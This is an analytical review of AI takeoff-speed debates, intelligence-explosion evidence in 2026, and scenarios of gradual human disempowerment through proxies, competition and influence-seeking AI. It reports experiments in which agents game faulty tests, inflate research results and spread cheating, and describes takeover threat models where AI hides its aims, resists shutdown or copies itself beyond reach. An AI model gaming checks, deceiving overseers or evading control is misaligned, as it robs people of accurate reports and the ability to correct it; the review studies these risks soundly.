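AIs that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. If a project spends 80% of its time on thinking and programming and 20% waiting for experiments, making the thinking and programming ten times faster makes the whole project only about 3.6 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the project would be only five times faster.

Whether extra thinking can replace experiments is an open question. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this by applying two models to sparse data on AI companies, and gets opposite answers. In the main model, researchers can largely make up for limited computing power with more thought, so a computing shortage need not stop an explosion. In the second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, thinking and computing power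 are strong complements, so more of one achieves little without more of the other.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the research. If a system's running costs come equally from two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that algorithm's cost to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI cannot yet improve.

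Physical production is slower still, because people have to build chip factories and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the wider world would still change soon. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total thinking done by AI grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that once the AI total is close to the human total, AI will drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth.

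Physical bottlenecks don't necessarily help people see the danger coming, since an explosion confined to software could be over before the wider economy had changed much. But they might delay the harm. In *AI 2027*, the AI waits to attack until it has the robots it needs to keep its own industry running.

### Christiano and Davidson on slower takeoffs

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano argues that people will build many useful but less capable systems before they build an overwhelmingly powerful one. An AI that is excellent at improving AI will come after one that is mediocre at it. Companies compete to profit from each step, so it would be surprising if they overlooked an easy change that suddenly made a weak system overwhelmingly powerful. The effects of AI should therefore show up in the economy well before anyone loses control of it.

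Yudkowsky's main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have fairly similar brains, but only humans built cities and went to the Moon, so a modest change in design can apparently make an enormous difference. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies do select for useful abilities and would have noticed and exploited weaker versions of them earlier. This is a good reason to expect early signs, but it doesn't show that the later steps will be slow.

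Christiano identifies a slow takeoff by a four-year doubling of world output, which would require growth of about 19% a year. At 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. A slow takeoff in his sense also means more powerful AI earlier, because AI makes a large difference while it is still developing.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) directly estimates the length of the transition. He measures it from when AI could do 20% of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to when it could do all of them, regardless of whether companies have replaced the workers.

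Davidson measures the gap between the two points in "effective compute", the computing power used for training adjusted for better algorithms. He thinks the more capable AI might need anywhere from ten to a billion times as much, most likely around 10,000 times. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. In his model, investment rises as AI becomes more useful, and AI takes over more of the research, so the median is about three years. He expects AI far beyond human ability within another year.

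One of Davidson's examples shows why the last stage is so short. Suppose doubling the quality of AI software has come to require 4 million researcher-years. A company that has just trained a human-level AI might have the computing power to run 100 million copies of it. If the work were divided evenly among them, it would take about two weeks, but he estimates roughly a month. His model produces no explosion if the copies cannot work in parallel or spend most of their time waiting for other inputs, but he thinks a moderate bottleneck is more realistic.

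Many of these inputs are guesses, but the two sides of the takeoff debate differ less than the words "fast" and "slow" suggest. Three or four years would give people time to notice what was happening and try several responses, but it is far shorter than the 24 years needed to cut emissions to zero on even the fastest pathway in the climate assessments.

### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

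The first thorough outside measurement came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

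The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analysis choices, and only 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

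If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this speed-up by working backwards from METR's result. Capability also depends on training compute, which AI has not accelerated, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as researchers. If both matter equally, the speed-up in research labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

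A tenfold speed-up spread over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues used would be about 15% per point, right at their threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since Anthropic's newer models have gained further points. But Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% dates from September, and the margin below the threshold now looks thinner. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current speed-up several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

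Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computers for their experiments. When he counts those computers, the share due to AI falls below 50%. The feedback condition requires that AI alone could keep progress accelerating if the supply of computers and people stopped growing. Anthropic is adding both, so its doubled pace doesn't show whether the condition is met.

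A test by the research group Epoch AI in October is less favourable to the fast scenario. Epoch gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5 found no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still did not match its method.

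The two findings are compatible. AI can greatly speed up human researchers who choose the problems and check the answers, and still fail at a whole project on its own. Good's argument depends on an AI that can do the whole project. Owen and Bye tested only one task, though, and they note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago.

AI researchers took the scenario seriously before any of these results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025 with researchers at leading companies, universities and elsewhere. Twenty of the researchers called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to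 automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers pointed to the progress they had seen from inside, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. The sample leans towards people interested in the subject, since only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what researchers disagree about than of how many hold each view.

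### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Yudkowsky and Bostrom often seem to imagine a "brain in a box" scenario, in which AI is unimpressive for years and then one system quickly becomes far more capable than everything else in the world. A small mistake in that system's goals is then catastrophic because nobody has encountered the problem before.

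Garfinkel expects that if AI improves gradually, people will meet the same problem in weaker systems first. An AI that tends to deceive its users would do so clumsily at some point, and its developers would catch it and have a commercial reason to fix it. They could also refuse to use systems they didn't trust. He concluded that the classic arguments don't justify much confidence in a catastrophe, but not that AI is safe.

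The Epoch AI test provides evidence both for and against this objection. The two models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate their results. The researchers caught them, and nobody came to harm. But these were among the most capable models available, from companies with strong reasons to want honest research assistants, so early detection had evidently not led to a reliable fix.

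Defenders of the classic view have several replies. Yudkowsky argues that however smoothly AI abilities grow, there is still a first time that an AI is capable enough to defeat humanity. Fixes that worked on weaker systems get their first real test at that moment. Developers trying to remove bad behaviour may also train a system to hide it instead, so the smaller failures stop appearing but the problem remains. And continuous change can still be too fast for people to respond in time. The systems in *AI 2027* improve step by step, but the people in charge have only weeks to respond to the decisive warning.

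The argument in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires only that people build a superintelligence and fail to give it the right goals, whether or not it arrives overnight.

The brain in a box has turned out to describe AI development poorly. More than a year of measurable acceleration has come before any explosion, much as Christiano expected. Garfinkel's objection is therefore strong against a scenario in which nobody sees an explosion coming. It is weaker against a transition of a year or two, in which people see the problem in weaker systems but have to solve it before much stronger ones arrive.

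### The four questions for an intelligence explosion

A clear warning could come a few weeks before the point of no return, or not at all if the AI conceals its aims. Whether a warning leaves enough time depends on the response. A month would be enough for a company that needs a day to shut down a system, but not for governments that need two years to agree on a treaty.

The acceleration at Anthropic is an early sign, but experts still dispute its size and cause, so it isn't yet a clear warning. The public also learned of it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By then nearly four months had passed, which could be most of a fast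 takeoff.

The leaders of a few AI companies and the governments with power over them are best placed to respond. This group is much smaller than the one that has to cut emissions, so in principle it could act quickly. However, its members compete with one another, and outsiders may not know when to press them. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep AI that can do AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release.

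People become less able to respond as the explosion proceeds. They understand less of the research once AI does most of it, and checking each step slows the company down. One professor told Field and colleagues that humans would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

People can easily reverse the process at first by switching the system off or going back to an older model. They can no longer do this once the AI can resist or has copied itself beyond their reach. A takeoff of a few months therefore justifies almost no onset discount. A takeoff of three or four years justifies some, but only if people use the early years to develop the ability to stop the process.

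## Slow loss of control through measurable targets and competition

A takeoff of several years would give companies and governments time to put AI to work almost everywhere. Two well-known stories describe how people could then lose control. Christiano told the first in *What failure looks like* (2019), and the AI researcher Andrew Critch told the second in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In both, people hand over one task after another because they benefit from doing so, and no single AI has to outwit the world overnight. AI safety researchers have since been surveyed about scenarios of this kind.

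### Targets that stand in for what people want

Christiano begins with the limits of trial and error. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help has succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between goals that people can measure and goals they can't, since it can search a huge number of strategies for any measurable goal.

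Institutions therefore rely on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 60% of them, so the police record 600. Halving the burglaries would cut the recorded figure to 300. But the figure would also be 300 if burglaries rose to 1,200 and the police discouraged residents from reporting all but a quarter of them. Training an AI system to reduce reported crime would reward both outcomes equally, and discouraging reports may be easier than preventing burglaries. Christiano expects law enforcement to hide its failures in this way, while companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators.

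For a while, people notice such problems and choose better proxies. For example, the city could survey households. But as the economy becomes more complicated, people can no longer do the checking themselves, so they use AI for that too, and the checking AI needs a measurable target of its own. Eventually any large reform would lower the scores of many AI systems, and those systems work against it.

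A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree about whether anything is wrong, because for a while most people really are getting richer and the damage looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Christiano doubts there would be a definite moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. People may survive, but they lose any real ability to influence where society goes.

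### One firm in the production web

In Critch's story, the main cause of the loss of control is competition, not any single company or AI. His "production web" is a network of automated companies that trade with one another. The managers of one such company, perhaps a cement maker, buy software that analyzes its cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. The advice is good, so they soon let the software direct the staff.

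Competition can force a cautious manager to automate, even one who would prefer to wait. Suppose every firm in the industry sells cement for $100 a tonne and spends $95 making it. Then the manager's rivals automate, which cuts their costs to $85, and they lower the price to $90. They still earn $5 a tonne, but the manager who waited now loses $5. None of the firms can afford to refuse, even though automating leaves them earning no more per tonne than before. If the manager resigns on principle, the owners can hire someone who will buy the software.

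The cement company then finds that other automated firms negotiate faster than firms run by people, so it trades mostly with them. One of these firms develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years the cement company has replaced its workers and given them generous retirement packages. Banks run by people are too slow for it, so it switches to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace its transactions.

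The company's board can no longer tell whether the company serves people or only keeps them content. The courts can do little, because antitrust law protects consumers from harm, and consumers are getting excellent goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the automated companies are dangerous, their factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies keep expanding production until they use up or ruin the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people need to live.

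Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. Software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate instead of losing their customers. In one version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Shutting down one company would similarly change little, so he wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each AI system safe.

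The last step of Critch's story is the weakest. One reader objected that a firm whose AI served its shareholders would be just as automated and efficient, but would not use its resources against their interests. Competition explains why owners give up decisions, but it doesn't fully explain why they stop benefiting. In the story, they stop because training has given the companies goals that nobody understands, so the story also depends on something like Christiano's problem. Even loyal AI would leave some danger, because shareholders can profit from damage that falls mostly on other people, as they do with carbon emissions.

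The early steps are easier to believe. The AI company Anthropic expects some institutions to become "agent-only" where AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are faster or cheaper than people.

### A slow build-up with a sudden end

The second part of Christiano's essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whichever version of a system scores best, and a system that wants influence has reason to score well, because high scores lead people to give it more to do. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals make influence useful, which suggests it could happen often. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any are sophisticated enough to fake it.

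Testing could make matters worse. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, they also favour systems that are good at seeming honest. Once those systems can outthink the people checking them, the checkers will need AI to help them, and that AI may also seem honest without being so.

At first the influence-seeking systems provide useful services and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People understand the danger in general terms but can't agree on how large it is, and reducing it would be expensive. If engineers fix the small failures quickly, there may never be a medium-sized disaster that persuades governments to spend the money.

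Then a shock occurs, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail, and the unfamiliar conditions this creates cause others to fail. The influence-seeking systems now have more to gain by taking control than by cooperating, and people can't get rid of them afterwards. Christiano also describes a version without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

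This combination can leave very little usable time. Suppose the build-up takes fifteen years and people would need five years to reduce their dependence on the systems. If the first warning that convinces governments is the shock itself, a month before the damage is beyond repair, the usable time is about minus five years. If governments had accepted a warning in year five, it would have been plus five years, even though the catastrophe would be just as slow. A takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and still end about as abruptly as the intelligence explosion in the previous section.

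### A decisive lead in a slow takeoff

Even in a slow takeoff, rival developers may not be able to restrain one another. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that one of them could pull far ahead. Kokotajlo thinks that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. He puts the chance that one project would gain such a lead at 30% or more, partly because a company can keep its discoveries secret more easily than an economy can.

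In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later identified a mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a company has 100 secret ideas and its rival needs a year to find them. If shared discoveries then make everyone ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the company would have to hold 1,000 secret ideas. Keeping a three-year lead through such a speedup would be almost as hard as extending it to thirty years at the old pace.

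The correction matters less if the leader's own discoveries cause most of the acceleration, because its rivals then don't speed up with it. Kokotajlo still thinks a company that does about 30% of the important research when the takeoff begins could probably gain a decisive lead. He imagines it gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism rather than military force, probably after its own AI has taken over the company. Christiano finds a decisive lead plausible for a major country but not for a company. A slow takeoff therefore makes domination by one actor less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kokotajlo has come to consider a version of Christiano's sudden ending the most plausible catastrophe.

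### Whether faults spread among AI agents

The sudden ending depends on many systems failing together. If ten systems each have a 5% chance of failing in a crisis and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If they share the same fault, that chance could be close to 5%.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether reward hacking spreads. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

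Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. The cheating rate was 4% among agents that saw only honest work in the record and 94% among those that saw an accepted cheat.

Some agents cheated without seeing any example. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not told this. Both groups had the same rule against cheating, but a description of the target was enough to make many agents break it. This resembles Christiano's worry about measurable targets.

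Catching the cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated too. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Over three further rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share of agents that cheated was only 12% after three rounds.

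But when these networks received a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A company that could identify such a model might avoid most of the problem.

The experiments differ greatly from an economy. Every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass without cheating, whereas a firm can usually sell a product without cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and the agents could not gain money or market share by cheating. The experiments also did not test whether people would miss the fault, because Vaid knew which test was wrong and could identify nearly every cheat.

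The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one of them found a flaw in the grading system. A way to exploit it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34, too quickly for a person checking the results once a day to intervene. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. Vaid notes that the agents that reported it had no way to stop it.

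The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour also seems to have spread between agents. The foundation has no evidence that any agent tried to report the behaviour. It is unclear how strongly it spread, because the agents that found the others' messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

### Correcting bad measures

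Firms and regulators correct bad measures all the time. A company changes a bonus that rewards its sales staff for the wrong things, and a regulator can rewrite a test that manufacturers are gaming. Garfinkel points out that people have relied on more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better.

Christiano agrees that corrections would work for a while, but he argues that they depend on people understanding what went wrong. In the past, the people who checked a measure were about as capable as the people who gamed it. That would stop being true if AI did the gaming and the checkers were human, or if the checkers were AI systems that people couldn't check. AI could also make checking take much less work, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the checks improve as fast as the ways around them. The historical record is good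 evidence about the first years of a slow takeoff, but weaker evidence about the years after people can no longer follow the work.

### Hanson's objection about delegation

Hanson argues in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear doesn't fit what economists know about delegation. People who hire an agent, such as a lawyer or a manager, can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to earn a little extra, called an agency rent, and the employer gets somewhat less than they hoped for.

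Hanson expects the losses from imperfect delegation to grow roughly in proportion to the work. If a task brings in $100 and delegating it imperfectly costs $10, a task twice as large brings in $200 and delegating it costs $20, so the employer is still better off. Delegation would end in ruin only if the losses outgrew the gains, and economists haven't found that smarter agents cause this. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with more capable ministers.

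Christiano replies that his story doesn't require unusually large agency rents. AI systems could earn ordinary ones and use them to gain influence, and people's share of influence could shrink even as they became richer. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while people's grows by 3%. After thirty years people are 2.4 times as rich but hold only half of the total. After fifty years they are more than four times as rich and hold about 5%. These growth rates are invented. AI systems would accumulate nothing if their human owners kept all the income, and Hanson thinks the owners could keep most of it. Christiano's story requires AI systems to divert some of that income and keep it.

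Other critics answered Hanson with the example of Edward V of England, who was twelve when his protector took the throne as Richard III. The example shows how much the economic models depend on courts that can enforce a contract. Courts might be unable to do that against a very capable AI, or in an economy that can't function without it. The example doesn't show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, because advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too.

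Economists have also rarely studied employers who are much less capable than their agents. Hanson says the existing models show no huge extra losses, and he puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different. But he lists hidden information and easy coordination between agents among the things that make delegation harder, and both may well apply to AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses principal-agent theory to describe how AI agents with their own goals could deceive the system that supervises them. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers the economics of delegation and the law of agency robust frameworks for many of the problems with AI agents. The theory helps identify dangerous conditions, but it doesn't establish that delegation to AI will stay safe.

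Hanson also said, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would know more later. Slow onset is a good reason to wait if the important details become clear before the point of no return, but in both Christiano's and Critch's stories they become clear afterwards.

### The four questions for both stories

A clear warning may never come in the measurable-target story, because people disagree about whether anything is wrong until they have little influence left. In the production web, everyone eventually agrees that something is wrong, but by then nobody can stop the companies. The influence-seeking systems may give some warning through early failures, and Vaid's experiments are an early sign of how faults can spread. Neither is yet enough to persuade governments to give up profitable automation.

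Managers, regulators and governments all have plenty of power to respond at first, but as with carbon emissions, whoever holds back on automation bears the cost alone. Cheap solar power has since made it easier for countries to cut emissions, whereas better AI makes it more expensive to keep people in charge.

Companies and regulators become less able to respond as the problem grows, because companies lose the staff who understood the work and regulators come to depend on AI to follow what companies do. The theory of gradual disempowerment extends this argument to institutions that no longer need people.

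Early on, a company can reverse its decision to delegate work to AI by hiring people again, if it can survive the higher costs, but a whole economy can't do this later. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees who are collectively much more powerful than humanity. People would have nobody else to do the work, and the employees could stop any attempt to replace them. In one of Critch's versions, governments can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

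Slow onset still justifies discounting the risk somewhat here, because people would have years to correct bad measures and agree on limits. The discount should be smallest for the influence-seeking systems, which can look harmless until the shock. In all these cases, the chance of a failed response is probably closer to 80%, as in the first section's example of a shrinking ability to respond, than to 10%, as in its example of thirty useful years.

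## Gradual disempowerment in the economy, culture and the state

Christiano's and Critch's stories depend on AI systems that end up pursuing something their owners never wanted. In a January 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control even if each AI system did its own job as instructed. They presented a shorter version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year. In their view, companies, governments and cultures can't neglect people completely because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people, without anyone having planned it.

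The paper makes six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems depend on human work and thought.
3. Both kinds of influence weaken as the systems come to depend less on people.
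4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread.
6. If several systems drift far enough, the likely result is the disempowerment of humanity.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is hard to test because no society has ever run without human labour. The historical evidence is mixed. Slave plantations depended entirely on the people they abused, so being needed does not protect people who can't withhold their work. Courts and voting rights may therefore protect people more than the paper suggests. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done appalling things while relying on human labour, but they reply that this reliance still set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

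### Wages and consumer spending

About 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. The two are connected because most people can buy things mainly because they can do useful work. If AI did that work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, workers would buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what they want.

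Earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to learn the new tasks too, leaving workers with no other work to take up.

A government that waits for wages to fall could recognize disempowerment late, because wages may rise in the early stages of automation. In a simplified model that the paper adapts from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. While AI does only some tasks, output grows and the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Once few such tasks are left, too many people compete for them and wages collapse.

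The decline can also begin before AI is able to do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they have less reason to invest in training for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

According to Kulveit and colleagues, states that needed taxes and soldiers had a reason to educate people and give them political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed two generations later. "Rentier states", which live largely on income from sources such as oil, need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal.

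In a hypothetical country that taxes all income at 30%, automation triples output, but wages fall from 600 billion to 150 billion a year.

| Billions a year | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 150 |
| Tax revenue | 300 | 900 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 180 | 45 |
| Revenue lost if people do a fifth less work | 36 (12%) | 9 (1%) |

A large strike costs the government at least 12% of its revenue before automation and 1% afterwards. The first figure is probably higher, because many machines would stand idle. Schools also become a worse investment. Suppose spending 10 billion on them used to raise wages by 50 billion, which brought the government 15 billion in tax. If the same spending now raises wages by only 5 billion, it brings in 1.5 billion.

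The government could replace the lost wages by paying citizens 450 billion a year. Their income before tax would return to the original 600 billion, but three quarters of it would come from a state that hardly needs them. Economic leverage would have shifted from citizens to the government.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. That argument supports acting early, but a state that relies on AI taxes for its revenue is also the kind of state that would lack that incentive. The tax could pay for people's needs without restoring their bargaining power.

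The comparison with oil states is also less bleak than *Position* suggests. The paper describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is badly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both have used oil money to pay for extensive public services, while giving citizens little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a state can treat people well materially without relying on taxes on their wages, and that strong institutions can survive a shift to other revenue if they are in place beforehand.

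A state depends on people for more than tax. Even a dictator needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a coup. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. AI could also write and interpret laws that citizens can't follow without asking another AI.

### Culture made by and for machines

Ideas have always needed people to pass them on. Some spread because they help people, as recipes and crafts do, while others exploit human weaknesses. But an ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit would no longer hold once AI systems could create and pass on culture themselves.

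Their early example is Sydney, the name Microsoft's Bing chatbot used for itself in early 2023, when it became volatile and sometimes manipulative. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. So a pattern of behaviour can pass from one AI to another through public text, though this one spread because people found it fascinating.

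AI could also change culture faster than people can adapt. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online radicalisation, and the paper predicts subtler versions of both. A gradual loss of human influence can therefore include episodes too fast for ordinary social learning.

People could lose influence over culture as a whole even if human culture does not decline. Many Indigenous artists in North America have better tools and larger audiences than earlier generations, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Culture is the hardest of the three domains to assess because it shapes what people want. If people come to prefer AI companions and AI-made stories, observers will disagree about whether those people have lost anything.

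### How a loss in one place weakens the others

People could try to use the institutions that still serve them to repair those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this often moves the problem elsewhere. Redistribution would protect people whose labour is no longer needed, but make them depend on the state. Giving the state power over AI-made media would protect people from manipulation, but also let officials decide what citizens may read. More direct democracy would give citizens more control over the state, but leave policy more exposed to whatever shapes public opinion.

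Companies can also turn economic power into political and cultural power. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. This example supports the paper only in part, because many governments eventually restricted smoking and public opinion turned against it. The tobacco companies needed human customers and faced human officials and juries. An industry that sold mainly to other automated companies, as in Critch's production web, would be harder to restrain.

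### "Wouldn't humans notice?"

Kulveit and colleagues answer "not necessarily" because the companies that replace people would have growing political power. But that reason is mostly about coordination, since people might see that they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it.

Gradual disempowerment contradicts the third premise of the onset-speed argument, that a response can still work when people make it. Strikes work when employers need workers, boycotts work when companies need customers, and mass protests work partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on the crowd. In gradual disempowerment, the harm is the loss of these means of response, whereas climate change leaves them mostly intact.

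The reply is strong for the later stages but much weaker for the early ones, because people still have nearly all of these means today. The paper therefore also has to explain why they wouldn't use them in time. One explanation is that the economy could be booming. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers another, describing a scenario in which governments keep rushing to help visibly collapsing industries while the slower loss of human influence continues. This is a plausible account of political attention, but a scenario can't show how likely it is. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, adds that the problem is difficult to prevent at the source because people want the capable AI that causes it.

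Suppose labour's share of income starts at 60% and falls by three points a year, and that workers can force through protective laws only while it is above 30%. They have ten years. If most people accept the danger in year eight and the laws take four years to pass and enforce, the laws come two years too late. If most people accept it in year three, the laws are in place with three years to spare. Nobody has measured such a threshold, and real political power is unlikely to vanish at a single point, but the example shows how an early warning could determine whether workers can still protect themselves.

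Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out the opposition that such changes would provoke.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that permanent disempowerment requires people to lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone doesn't meet either condition. People depend on doctors and power companies but can still change the rules both operate under.

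A disempowered population might vote for a government that orders AI systems to hand work back to people, but their country would then fall behind its rivals economically. If one country returned to human control and grew by 4% a year while a rival that started with an equally large economy grew by 10%, the rival's economy would be about three times as large after twenty years. The slower-growing country would be at a serious military disadvantage, but small countries survive beside large ones, and a treaty could reduce the gap.

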